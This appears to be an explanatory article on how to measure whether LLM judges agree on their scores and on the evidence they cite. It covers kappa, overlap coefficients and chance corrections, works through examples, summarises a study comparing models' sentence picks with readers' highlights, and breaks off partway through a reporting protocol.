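# When language models give the same score for different reasons: agreement on numbers and agreement on evidence

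## Scores, cited evidence and two kinds of agreement

Language models now do much of the reading that graders, analysts and research assistants used to do. Given a text and a set of instructions, a model returns a number or a verdict, such as how clearly a company states its climate targets, how good a student's essay is, or which of two chatbot replies is better. Often the instructions also require the model to cite the parts of the text that support its answer. Two models that read the same text can therefore agree or disagree on both the answer and the evidence, and they may give the same answer while citing different passages.

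In an invented example, an analyst cuts a company's sustainability report into 27 numbered passages and gives them to two models, A and B. Each model must score from 1 to 5 how explicitly the company commits itself to cutting emissions, and list the passages that justify the score. Both give a 4. Model A cites a target for 2030 (passage 3), a target for 2050 (8), a table of yearly emissions (14) and an auditor's statement (21). Model B cites the 2050 target (8), a pledge by the chief executive (11), a plan to close a coal plant (19) and a note on suppliers (25). The lists have only passage 8 in common, but a reader who sees only the scores will think that model B has confirmed model A's result.

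In *Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring*, Kokubu (2026) gave four models from four companies an average of about 27 passages on each of ten Japanese firms. The models returned whole-number scores from 1 to 5 and the identifiers of the passages they cited for each score.

An LLM judge is a large language model used to score or rank texts, usually against a rubric. The rubric is a written standard. It names the qualities that count, describes where one score level ends and the next begins, and may say what sort of evidence each judgement needs. The score is the single number or verdict the judge returns for an item. Cited evidence is the passages, facts or considerations the judge gives in support of the score.

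Some scoring systems make citations checkable. In the system described in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), software splits the text into sentences or paragraphs, and the judge works through a fixed checklist and returns evidence with its decisions. The system then tests whether that evidence meets the rules for each type of item. A citation that passes is anchored to the text, but it may not have contributed to the score.

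The rationale is the judge's whole stated justification, including the cited evidence and how that evidence is supposed to affect the score. Model A's rationale might be that two dated targets outweigh the missing figures on suppliers. Another model could cite the same two targets but give them little weight because they come too late. It helps to keep the terms "rationale" and "cited evidence" separate because models can cite the same evidence and reason differently from it.

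Score-level agreement is how closely two models' scores match on the same items. Evidence-level agreement is how much the evidence they cite for those items overlaps. The two dissociate when one is high and the other is low.

### The four combinations

Suppose first that A and B both give a score of 4 and both cite passages 3 and 8. They agree on both score and evidence, and there is little to explain. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports a real example from the Thai bar exam. Three LLM judges gave one contested answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5, and each named the same section of the law in its justification.

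The three human examiners who marked that same answer agreed on the evidence but not on the score. All three accepted the candidate's conclusion as correct, but one gave the answer a 1 and the others gave it a 7 and an 8. The marking scheme did not specify how to treat an answer that reaches the right result but leaves out a decisive citation. One examiner classed the reasoning as "unusable" and the other two called it good, though all three had noticed the same fact.

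LLM judges, too, can cite the same evidence and give different scores. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models rate the earnings calls of large American companies, in which managers take questions from analysts, for political risk among other things. In a call from November 2024, managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model quoted the remarks on tariffs and gave the call 0.75 for political risk. The model from Alibaba's Qwen family also mentioned the tariff discussion, but judged that it did not amount to significant political risk and gave the call 0.00. The Qwen model gave exactly 0.00 to more than 99% of all the calls, so it seems to have applied a much narrower definition of political risk.

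A larger experiment suggests that this pattern is common when judges choose between two replies. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compares judges' overall choices with their verdicts on separate attributes of the replies. Two judges' attribute verdicts agreed 91.9% of the time when they picked the same winner and 85.9% of the time when they picked different winners. These averages exclude two judges whose attribute verdicts depended heavily on the order of the replies. On one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which was better even though their attribute verdicts agreed. Attribute verdicts are less specific than cited passages, since a judge can call a reply clearer without showing where it is clearer. But they do contribute to the overall choice, and in this experiment judges agreed on them far more than on the choice itself.

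Two models can also disagree on both the score and the evidence. In the invented case, B might give a 2 and cite passages 11 and 19 as vague promises, while A gives its 4 for the dated targets. Boustanifar and Mansouri found something similar in what looked like their most mechanical task, in which the models had to count names, dates, sums of money and other specific items, then divide by the number of words. For the typical transcript, OpenAI's model counted 12 such items and Google's counted 100. The ratios had the lowest correlation of the thirteen measures in the study, 0.23 on average, and the written justifications were also less alike than for any other measure.

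The remaining combination is the one in the opening example, equal scores based on different evidence. It is the awkward one in practice, because someone who sees two 4s has no reason to go back to the report, as they would if the scores were 4 and 2.

### Measuring how closely scores match

The simplest measure is exact match, the share of texts to which both models give the same score. It is easy to understand but strict, especially on a fine scale. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had three models each mark 996 short science answers three times. Each mark was the average of five ratings from 0 to 4. GPT gave exactly the same mark across runs only 36.1% of the time, although its marks changed by an average of just 0.24 points.

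That second figure is the mean absolute difference, which is the average gap between the two scores for each text, ignoring which score is higher. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, also divide this average by the length of the scale, so that a half-point gap on a 0 to 5 scale counts the same as a ten-point gap on a 0 to 100 scale.

Two models' scores can correlate perfectly without ever matching. Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired scores fit a straight line, and Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so only the order of the texts matters. Both range from −1 to 1. If model A gives four reports 2, 3, 4 and 5, and model B gives the same reports 1, 2, 3 and 4, both correlations equal 1, although B scores every report one point lower. Raising or lowering all of B's scores by one point would not change either correlation.

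Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) explain in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that whether this matters depends on what the scores are for. A rater who always marks lower does no harm if the scores are used only to rank items, but the gap matters if somebody acts on the number itself. Zhao and Li's results show how even a small gap can affect results that depend on a pass mark. Scores from GPT and Qianwen, the Qwen model in their study, correlated at 0.90, and GPT's were only 0.175 of a point higher on average. But answers marked correct in the official key averaged 3.18 with GPT and 2.92 with Qianwen, on either side of the pass mark of 3. GPT passed 69% of these answers and Qianwen passed 50%.

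Neither exact match nor the mean difference makes any allowance for luck. Two models that hand out many 4s will often coincide whatever the texts contain. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

P is the observed share of matches, and C is the share expected if each model kept its own mix of scores but assigned them without regard to the texts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

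Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa charges more for larger gaps. Hong and colleagues use the quadratic version, which is common in automated essay marking:

κw = 1 − [Σ w(i,j) · O(i,j)] / [Σ w(i,j) · E(i,j)], with w(i,j) = (i − j)² / (U − L)²

O(i,j) is the share of texts that the first model scores i and the second scores j, and E(i,j) is the share expected by chance. U and L are the top and bottom of the scale, and the sums run over every pair of scores. On a scale of 1 to 5, a gap of one point has a weight of 1/16, a gap of two points 4/16, and a gap of four points the full weight of 1. A linear version uses weights proportional to the gap.

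For the four reports that B always marks one point lower, quadratic weighted kappa is 0.71. This is below the correlation of 1, so it does reflect the difference in level, but it is still fairly high for two models that never give the same score. Plain kappa for the same scores is −0.23.

The choice of statistic can therefore decide whether two models seem to agree. On emission targets, for example, Kokubu's judges had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 but a weighted kappa of 0.36. In essay marking, *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) gives no pooled estimate because the studies it reviews report their results so inconsistently. An "agreement of 0.8" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

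### When most texts get the same score

Raw agreement misleads most when judges bunch their scores, which they often do. Suppose A and B each score ten company reports. Each gives nine of them a 4 and one a 5, but they pick different reports for the 5. They match on eight reports out of ten, so their raw agreement is 0.80, which seems high. By chance, both would give a 4 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would give a 5 with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so C is 0.82. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11.

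| Measure | B always one point below A (four reports) | Nine 4s and a different 5 (ten reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0% | 80% |
| Mean absolute difference | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | 1.00 | −0.11 |
| Plain kappa | −0.23 | −0.11 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 | −0.11 |

The negative value looks odd beside 80% agreement, and statisticians have long debated such results. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, trace the paradox to two papers that Feinstein and Cicchetti published in 1990. In one of their example tables, two raters both answer yes in 90 of 100 cases and disagree on the other ten, which gives a kappa of −0.05. In two other tables the raters agree on 85% of cases, but kappa is 0.70 where yes and no are about equally common and 0.32 where yes is much more common.

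One response is to replace kappa with Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the twenty scores given to the ten company reports, AC1 is about 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. Kappa seems the better guide if the question is whether the two models distinguish between reports in the same way. Each model made only one distinction, scoring one report above the rest, and they picked different reports. But kappa is fragile here, because it would have been 1 if B had given its 5 to the same report as A.

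Skewed scores can also make kappa misleading for ranking models. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* compares three models' ratings with a consensus among specialists. Each model matched the consensus between 50.6% and 51.8% of the time. Their weighted kappas ranged from 0.076 to 0.191, and the model with the highest raw agreement had the lowest kappa. Gwet's statistic for graded scores was about 0.35 for all three. Grouping the five-point ratings into three levels by a different rule changed the models' ranking by kappa.

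For most LLM judges, the more common mistake is to trust raw agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges against human preferences on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot replies. Every judge's exact match exceeded its kappa by at least 33 percentage points, and an advertised agreement of 85% corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Part of that drop probably comes from ties, because exact match leaves out the pairs that people called a tie. With only two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), Prometheus-2, a model built specially for judging, matched other judges on 42 to 52% of verdicts, but its kappas were between 0.01 and 0.07, so nearly all of that agreement was what chance would give.

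A small average error can also make a judge look better than it is. Li and colleagues compared the average scores of six models with those of twelve people. The typical gap was 8.5% of the scale on MT-Bench and 10.2% on a test of sentence similarity, so the models appear to do slightly better on MT-Bench. But the intraclass correlation was much lower on MT-Bench (0.52) than on sentence similarity (0.91). This measure compares real differences between items with disagreement between raters, and it counts a constant gap as disagreement. When scores are close together, a judge can have a small average error without being able to tell good texts from poor ones.

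### Equal scores and equal totals

The comparison so far has been text by text, but many claims that two models are equally good are based on totals. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's accuracy is the share it answers correctly. Two models that each answer 70 of the same 100 questions correctly have equal accuracy, but may have as few as 40 correct answers in common.

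In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared many models' answers to MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines, and GPQA, which has 448 expert-level science questions, and counted how often each pair of models gave different answers. Pairs with similar accuracy differed on 16 to 66% of MMLU-Pro questions, with the highest rates among weaker models. Where both models scored above 60%, the range was 16 to 38%, and on GPQA it was 17 to 32%. The prompts were fixed and the models answered without random sampling, so Yang and Wang attribute the differences to the models themselves.

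They conclude that models which answer 70% of questions correctly get different questions right. That is plausible, but the counts do not quite prove it. Two models could miss the same 30 questions in 100 but choose different wrong options each time. They would then disagree on 30% of the test while getting exactly the same questions right. Settling the point requires comparing the models' right and wrong answers question by question. *BioEVAL* (2026) does this for 21 models on bioengineering questions, and finds a group of accurate models that tended to succeed and fail on many of the same ones. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) does it for systems that answer questions from collections of documents. Systems of similar ability agreed moderately on which questions they got right, with kappas of about 0.4 to 0.6. Between people and each system, kappa was only 0.06 to 0.24,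 although overall accuracy was similar. Two test-takers with similar totals can therefore share most of their correct answers, or overlap barely more than chance would produce.

When researchers use a model's answers as data, it matters which items the model gets wrong. Yang and Wang simulated a drug study in which software checks 10,000 patient records for side effects and the drug's true effect is 1.0. Two of the simulated programs were almost equally accurate, at 93.6% and 93.8%. One missed side effects mainly in treated patients, which gave an estimated effect of 0.37, while the other missed them mainly in untreated patients, which gave 1.43. A third program was only 85% accurate, but its errors were random, and its estimate of 0.62 was closer to the true effect than either of the others.

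They then repeated two published studies with language models in place of the original human coders. In the first, eight models rescored essays from a trial of a school literacy programme. All eight sets of scores showed a benefit, but its size ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the human graders' scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders' did not give the closest estimate of the benefit. The second study, using human coders, had found that Russian state television links officials more often with good economic news than with bad. Two of the eight models produced the opposite result, and pairs of coders disagreed on 29 to 66% of the news fragments.

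Averaging can also hide disagreement on individual items. In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026), three models rated 6,858 quotations from scientific articles. Their agreement on single quotations was 0.76 by Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa. For whole articles, their results correlated at 0.96 to 0.97. Some of this increase may come from the change of statistic, since correlation is unaffected when one model scores consistently higher than another, while alpha is lowered. But scattered disagreements over single quotations also tend to cancel out when an article has enough of them.

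Comparing answers item by item reveals more than comparing totals, but it still leaves out the reasons for them. Exact match, mean absolute difference, correlation and kappa are all calculated only from two columns of scores, so swapping the passages that models A and B cite for the company report, or deleting both lists, would change none of them.

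## Measuring how far cited evidence agrees

Comparing citations takes more decisions than comparing scores. An analyst has to decide what counts as one piece of evidence and when two models have cited the same piece. The raw overlap means little until the analyst compares it with the overlap expected by chance and with how consistently each model cites the same evidence when asked again.

### Choosing the unit

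Numbered passages are the easiest evidence to compare. If software divides the text into numbered passages beforehand, two models that return the same number have cited the same evidence, and no interpretation is needed to match them. But a model may also support its score with a claim in its own words (emissions have fallen by a third since 2019), a criticism (there are no figures for suppliers) or a principle (dated targets count for more than pledges). These are closer to stated reasons, but they are harder to match because two models will rarely word them alike.

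The size of the unit also affects measured agreement. In the invented example of the company report, models A and B each cite four passages and share only passage 8. If the analyst had divided the report into nine sections of three passages each, A's passage 21 and B's passage 19 would have fallen in the same section. The models would then have shared two of their four citations, although neither model's output had changed.

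Very small units can also exaggerate how much data there is, because people and models tend to pick neighbouring sentences together. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, studied sentences that many readers had highlighted on web pages. A reader who highlights a paragraph marks every sentence in it, and 54.9% of the popular sentences sat next to another popular one, compared with the 25.3% expected from random placement. The 2,101 popular sentences formed only 1,378 unbroken runs, so they should not be counted as 2,101 separate choices.

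Two passages can carry the same information. If a company states its 2050 target in both the chief executive's letter and a table, A may cite the letter and B the table, and a comparison by passage number would count this as disagreement. The same problem arises in feature selection, the choice of which variables a statistical model should use. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares overlap measures that give credit for near-duplicates, and finds that some of them return misleadingly high values when several items on one list match a single item on the other. Pairing citations one to one avoids this, because a single citation of the 2050 target by B can then match only one of A's.

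### Overlap and the length of the lists

Suppose now that the analyst asks each model for exactly five of the 27 passages. A returns 3, 8, 14, 19 and 21, and B returns 8, 11, 14, 21 and 25. They share three passages, and together they name seven. The Jaccard overlap divides the first number by the second:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 3/7 ≈ 0.43

|A ∩ B| is the number of passages on both lists and |A ∪ B| the number on at least one. Someone told that two models share three citations out of five would probably think of 60%, and that is what the Dice coefficient gives. It divides twice the shared number by the combined length of the lists, which here is 6/10.

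Jaccard becomes hard to interpret when the lists differ in length. If A cites three passages and B cites nine, including all three of A's, Jaccard is 3/9, or 0.33. That is lower than in the previous example, even though B cites everything that A does. Jaccard can never exceed the length of the shorter list divided by the length of the longer one, so a terse model and a talkative one will seem to disagree whatever they cite. The overlap coefficient avoids this by dividing by the shorter list:

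overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

It equals 1 when all three passages are among the nine. But it would also equal 1 if B had cited all 27 passages, which would show nothing about B's judgement. An analyst who uses it should therefore report how long the lists were.

Passonneau (2006) proposed a compromise in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*. MASI multiplies Jaccard by a factor that depends on how the two lists relate. The factor is 1 if they are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other, and 0 if they share nothing. The pair in which one list contains the other gets 0.33 × 2/3, or 0.22, and the two lists of five get 0.43 × 1/3, or 0.14. MASI ranks the two pairs in the opposite order from Jaccard. MASI's order makes sense if leaving out a piece of evidence is a milder disagreement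 than choosing a different piece.

### Correcting for chance

Even two models that picked passages blindly would share some. If each picks k of n passages at random, they will share k²/n on average, which for five out of 27 is 25/27, or 0.93 of a passage. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, uses this to compute how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two lists achieve, where r is the number they share:

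(r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n) = (3 − 0.93) / (5 − 0.93) ≈ 0.51

The index is 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones. In the example, the models reach about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. One report is still weak evidence, because random lists of this length share three or more passages about 3% of the time. For lists of different lengths a and b, the expected number of shared passages is ab/n.

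Without the correction, long lists look more alike than short ones. Two random lists of five passages out of 27 have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.11, while two random lists of fifteen have about 0.39, nearly as high as the 0.43 in the example. The correction also removes most of the effect of comparing sections instead of passages. When A and B cited four passages each, the index was 0.12 for passages and 0.10 for sections, although the raw share was twice as high for sections.

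Kappa treats each of the 27 passages as a yes-or-no decision about whether to cite it. A and B both cite three passages and both leave out 20, so they agree on 23. Raw agreement is therefore 85%, but kappa is 0.51. This matches Kuncheva's figure, as it always does when the two lists are the same length.

Most of that 85% comes from passages that neither model cited. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) uses the drawing that can look like either a rabbit or a duck to illustrate the problem. People who disagree about which animal it shows will all agree that it is not a horse, and adding more animals to the list will raise their measured agreement without making them any more reliable on the point in dispute. Shared omissions are informative on an aircraft inspection checklist, where an engineer has looked at every item and most boxes should stay empty. They are usually less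 informative for citations, because a model allowed only five passages has to leave out 22, including some it may have thought relevant.

Statistics also differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Gwet's AC1 gives 0.79 for the same two lists, and a version of kappa that assumes 50% chance agreement gives 0.70. But two models that each picked five passages at random would average 0.57 on AC1 and 0.40 on this version of kappa, so neither is a good choice when models cite only a small part of a text. Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose the main measure in advance and report at least one alternative as a check.

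| Measure | Five and five, three shared | Three contained in nine |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Dice | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Overlap coefficient | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| MASI | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Kappa on 27 yes-or-no decisions | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Krippendorff's alpha extends the correction to any number of models and any way of measuring the distance between two lists:

α = 1 − Do/De

With MASI, the distance between two lists is 1 minus their MASI value. The average distance between lists for the same text is Do. The average distance between all pairs of lists in the data, whichever text or model they come from, is De. Suppose models A and B name kinds of evidence instead of passages. For one report, A names targets and audits while B names only targets. For another report, both name only pledges. The distance is 2/3 for the first report and 0 for the second, so Do is 0.33. The four lists form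 six pairs with an average distance of 0.78, which is De, so α is 1 − 0.33/0.78, or 0.57.

This works because "targets" means the same thing in every report. Passage 8 of one report, however, has nothing to do with passage 8 of another, so mixing passage lists across reports would give a meaningless De. The expected distance for passages has to come from random lists drawn within the same report. For the two lists of five, this gives 0.11 with MASI and 0.36 with Jaccard, compared with 0.51 for Kuncheva's index. All three figures are corrected for chance but still differ, so a corrected value is comparable only with others that use the same distance. *Auto-Features* (2026), which compares annotators' lists of car features, reports exact match, Dice, kappa, and alpha with MASI.

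When no formula exists for chance agreement, a simulation can estimate it. Marchal, Scholman and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing Annotation Quality in Multi-Label Annotations*, draw random lists that follow each coder's own mix of labels and list lengths, compute the overlap, and average it over many draws. Longer lists make chance overlap much more likely. With five possible labels, two coders who each choose one at random will match 20% of the time, but if each chooses two, they will have at least one in common 70% of the time. In the simulations, 90% agreement between coders who always gave two labels was about equivalent to 75% agreement between coders who gave one.

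Alpha still reduces agreement to a ratio of two averages. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) describes two invented datasets that both have an alpha of 0.33, although agreement is low in one and high in the other. A study of citations should therefore show how overlap varies from text to text. An average overlap of 0.5 could come from moderate overlap on every text, or from identical citation lists for half the texts and completely different lists for the rest.

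### Matching reasons written in a model's own words

Free-text reasons have no passage numbers to match. The crudest way to compare them is to count the words or short phrases they share. The count is easy to compute and check, but it misses paraphrases and is inflated by stock phrases that every model uses.

Embedding similarity handles paraphrase better. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The analyst then treats the two embeddings as vectors and measures how close their directions are. However, texts on the same topic also get similar embeddings, even when they disagree. "The company sets a firm target for 2030" and "the company fails to set a firm target for 2030" share nearly all their content but support opposite scores. A similarity of 0.8 between two whole justifications, such as those Boustanifar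 and Mansouri collected for earnings calls, also does not show how many separate reasons they share.

These scales are not interchangeable. *LITEX* (2025) compares explanations that OpenAI's GPT-4o and people gave for the same items. The average similarity was 0.05 by three-word sequences, 0.56 by embeddings and 0.88 by single parts of speech. The last figure is high mostly because English sentences contain similar proportions of nouns and verbs.

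A third approach sorts each reason into one of a fixed set of categories and compares the categories. *LITEX* does this for a task in which annotators explain why one sentence does or does not follow from another. Its eight categories include facts about the world, logical conflict and information absent from the first sentence. Two annotators sorted 201 explanations with a kappa of 0.86, so people can sort reasons consistently. Of the 1,002 items in the main set, each with one agreed label and at least three explanations, 613 had explanations from more than one category.

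Categories also pick up differences that highlighted words miss. For one item, two annotators highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One reasoned that people do not usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. But categories are coarse, since two models can both appeal to "facts about the world" while relying on different facts. Category profiles are coarser still because they record only how often each model uses each category. Like benchmark totals, they can match even if the two models never use the same category for the same report.

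The most flexible matcher is another language model, which reads both lists of reasons and decides which ones make the same point. It can handle paraphrase and negation, but it makes its own mistakes. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used this method to match peer-review comments. Checked against human judgments, the matcher scored 82.4% on F1, which balances false matches against missed ones. Pairing comments with the wrong paper reduced overlap from 30.85% to 0.43%.

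Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction for known error rates. They developed it for models that mark answers right or wrong, but it applies equally to a matcher that decides whether each of A's points appears on B's list:

true share = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of A's points that the matcher labels as matched, q₁ is the probability that it accepts a real match, and q₀ is the probability that it rejects a false one. Lee and colleagues use a q₁ of 0.9 and a q₀ of 0.7 as an illustration. With these values, if the matcher labels 40% of A's points as appearing on B's list, the corrected share is (0.4 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or about 17%. The same matcher would label 30% of A's points as matched even if the two lists had nothing in common.

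An analyst has to estimate q₀ and q₁ by checking a sample by hand, which adds uncertainty. With 100 real matches and 100 real non-matches in the sample, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 28% around that 17%, however many reports the matcher has processed. The analyst must also measure the error rates for the same decision that the formula uses. For example, if a matcher wrongly accepts 5% of single pairs and its errors are independent, it will find at least one false match in about 40% of cases when it compares a point with a list of ten.

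The correction can make the estimate worse if the matcher is poor. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that when the denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is small, slight errors in the estimated rates become large errors in the result. Reusing error rates estimated on one model's answers for another model is also risky. On biology questions, one judge's denominator was 0.09 for answers by one model and 0.38 for answers by another, and applying shared error rates in that subject produced a confident preference for the less accurate model. Reasons may likewise be easier to match when two models write in a similar style. Finding out which models share the most reasons therefore requires a separate hand-checked sample for each pair.

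### Self-agreement as a yardstick

A corrected overlap of 0.51 between A and B could mean that the models tend to cite different evidence, or that each model's citations vary from one run to the next. To tell these apart, the analyst has to run each model several times on the same text.

Suppose model A reads the report four times and cites five passages each time. Passages 3, 8 and 14 appear in every run, 21 in three runs, 11 and 19 in two runs each, and 25 in one. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, give a formula for any number of lists, which need not be the same length:

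Φ = 1 − [(1/d) Σ s²] / [(k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d)]

Here d is the number of passages, k̄ is the average length of the lists, and s² is the variance, across the runs, of whether each passage is cited. A passage cited in every run or in none has zero variance. For model A's four runs, Φ is 0.71, which is also the average of Kuncheva's index over the six pairs of runs. The formula is equivalent to Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, and Nogueira and colleagues give confidence intervals for Φ.

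If two lists from A agree at 0.71, but A's and B's lists agree at only 0.51, the models probably differ in what they cite. If two lists from A also agreed at only 0.51, random variation could explain all of the difference between A's and B's lists.

### Eighteen models and 2,523 sets of readers' marks

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) make the most thorough use of these ideas so far, in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*. They took 120 public web documents from a service, run by one of the two researchers, where people highlight pages for their own use. Readers had left 2,523 sets of highlights, with a median of 19 per document. By default, the service does not show readers one another's highlights.

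The researchers gave the same documents to 18 models from 11 vendors, all released between 2024 and 2026. Each model ranked all of a document's numbered sentences by importance, and the researchers kept the top fifth as its list. For each document, they excluded readers who had marked fewer sentences than that. If a reader had marked more, they randomly selected the same number from that reader's marks. The models did not score the documents, so the study measures which sentences they rank as important, not which ones they would cite to support a rating.

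Kuncheva's correction assumes that every sentence is equally likely to appear on a list. In practice both readers and models favour early sentences and long ones, and two lists can overlap for that reason alone. Nakayashiki and Watanabe therefore compared the real overlap with the overlap between altered lists, in which other sentences from a similar position in the document and of similar length took the place of the chosen ones:

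excess(A, B) = (|A ∩ B| − E|A′ ∩ B′|) / b

A′ and B′ are the altered lists, E is the average over many random replacements, and b is the number of sentences on each list. The result is the share of the list the two parties have in common beyond what position and length predict. It is not rescaled, so even identical lists score well below 1.

The lists from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 overlapped by 62.3%. Random lists would overlap by about 20%, but random lists matched for sentence position and length would overlap by 42.0%, so position and length accounted for about half of the models' apparent agreement beyond chance. Two readers' lists overlapped by 29.2%, compared with 25.2% for matched random lists. On the median document, where each list had 14 sentences, the two models shared 8.7 sentences and two readers shared 4.1. Position and length accounted for all but 2.8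 of the sentences the models shared and all but 0.6 of those the readers shared.

Controlling for position alone would not have been enough. In the companion study of the same documents, Nakayashiki and Watanabe built artificial lists from position and length only, so there was no real agreement with readers to find. Controlling only for position produced false positives in 20 to 36% of these tests, when the rate should have been 2.5%. Matching on both position and length lowered the rate to 4.5 to 7%.

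The expected overlap is also easy to get wrong, and the researchers had to replace two faulty ways of calculating it. Suppose a model has chosen two neighbouring sentences, and each has a 50% chance of being replaced by sentence 12. The chance that sentence 12 appears at least once is 75%, but one faulty version added the two chances together and treated it as certain to appear. This overstated the expected overlap, by almost a full sentence for the two models, and so understated the real agreement.

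The other error had the opposite effect and made the expected overlap too small. When two sentences in a list were replaced by the same sentence, the altered list became one sentence shorter, so the researchers were comparing full lists with shortened ones. Lists of closely clustered sentences shrank the most. Those from a crude method that takes the start of each document kept only 79% of their length, while the models' lists kept about 92%. The researchers noticed the error because the crude method seemed to agree with random choices, which no method can do consistently. The final version never uses the same replacement twice. With it, every comparison involving random choices is within 0.006 of zero, and ten comparisons between older, non-AI methods of picking sentences all fall between −0.011 and 0.011.

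| Comparison | Excess agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with itself, same prompt | 0.272 | 0.243 to 0.297 |
| GPT-5.4 with itself, reworded prompt | 0.248 | 0.223 to 0.271 |
| One reader, two random cuts of the same marks | 0.239 | 0.209 to 0.269 |
| GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 | 0.179 to 0.224 |
| GPT-4o with itself, same prompt | 0.101 | 0.083 to 0.119 |
| Two different readers | 0.040 | 0.029 to 0.052 |

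GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agreed with each other 75% as much as GPT-5.4 agreed with itself, and twice as much as the older GPT-4o agreed with itself. Two Google models agreed with each other at 0.289, slightly above GPT-5.4's self-agreement, though the difference is within the margin of error. The readers' self-agreement is less informative because it compares two random selections from a single reading. It would probably be lower if it compared a reader's marks with those the same reader made a month later.

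GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 are an atypical pair. Across all 153 pairs of models, the median agreement was 0.093, about 2.3 times the figure for two readers. In 99 pairs the whole interval lay above the readers' interval, while 28 pairs fell below the readers' average. The median was 0.041 for pairs of small models, the same as for two readers, and 0.164 for pairs of frontier models. The median also rose from 0.056 for pairs of models from 2024 to 0.178 for pairs from 2026, but the newer models were more often large and closed, so the effect of age is uncertain.

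The models' agreement with readers ranged from 0.006 to 0.047. No model, including four newer ones that the researchers tested later, did better than a second reader by more than the margin of error. The consensus of six readers predicted another reader's marks at about 0.056, so the models had some room to improve, although that estimate comes from only 15 documents. The researchers also compared the style of sentences that only models chose with the style of those that only readers chose. None of the 11 features they tested, such as definitions or the use of the first person, clearly separated the two groups when position and length were equal.

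The size of the gap between models and readers depends partly on how the researchers shortened the lists. A model's list contained its top choices, while a reader with many marks kept a random selection. When the researchers selected from the models' choices in the same random way, agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.203 to 0.122, or from about five times the readers' figure to about three times. When the comparison included only readers who had marked at least two and a half times as many sentences as it needed, neither those readers nor the similarly treated models agreed beyond chance. The evidence that the two models agree more than readers do is much stronger than the evidence for how much more. The models agreed more than readers on 79 of the 90 documents with enough readers for the test.

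The models may have agreed with each other more than the readers did partly because they all had the same instructions. The readers had none and were presumably reading for many different purposes. In a smaller follow-up on 79 documents, rewording the instructions preserved 91% of a model's self-agreement, while asking it to predict what a reader would highlight, instead of choosing what was important, preserved only 39%. Some of that drop may be because the model was worse at the new task, but the result suggests that a shared purpose alone produces a good deal of agreement. The study therefore shows that models with the same task choose more similar sentences than people reading for their own reasons, but not how the models would compare with people who had also been told to rank sentences by importance.

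### A protocol for reporting both levels

For a study in which models return scores with citations, these results suggest a fairly simple procedure.

1. Before collecting data, fix the unit, the overlap measure and the definition of chance. If possible, ask every model for the same number of citations. If the relevant passages tend to come early or run long, draw the random lists from passages of similar position and length.

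2. Run each model several times on each text, with at least one rewording of the prompt. With four runs per model there are 16 comparisons between A and B for each text, and six comparisons of each model with itself. Average each group and report all three figures.

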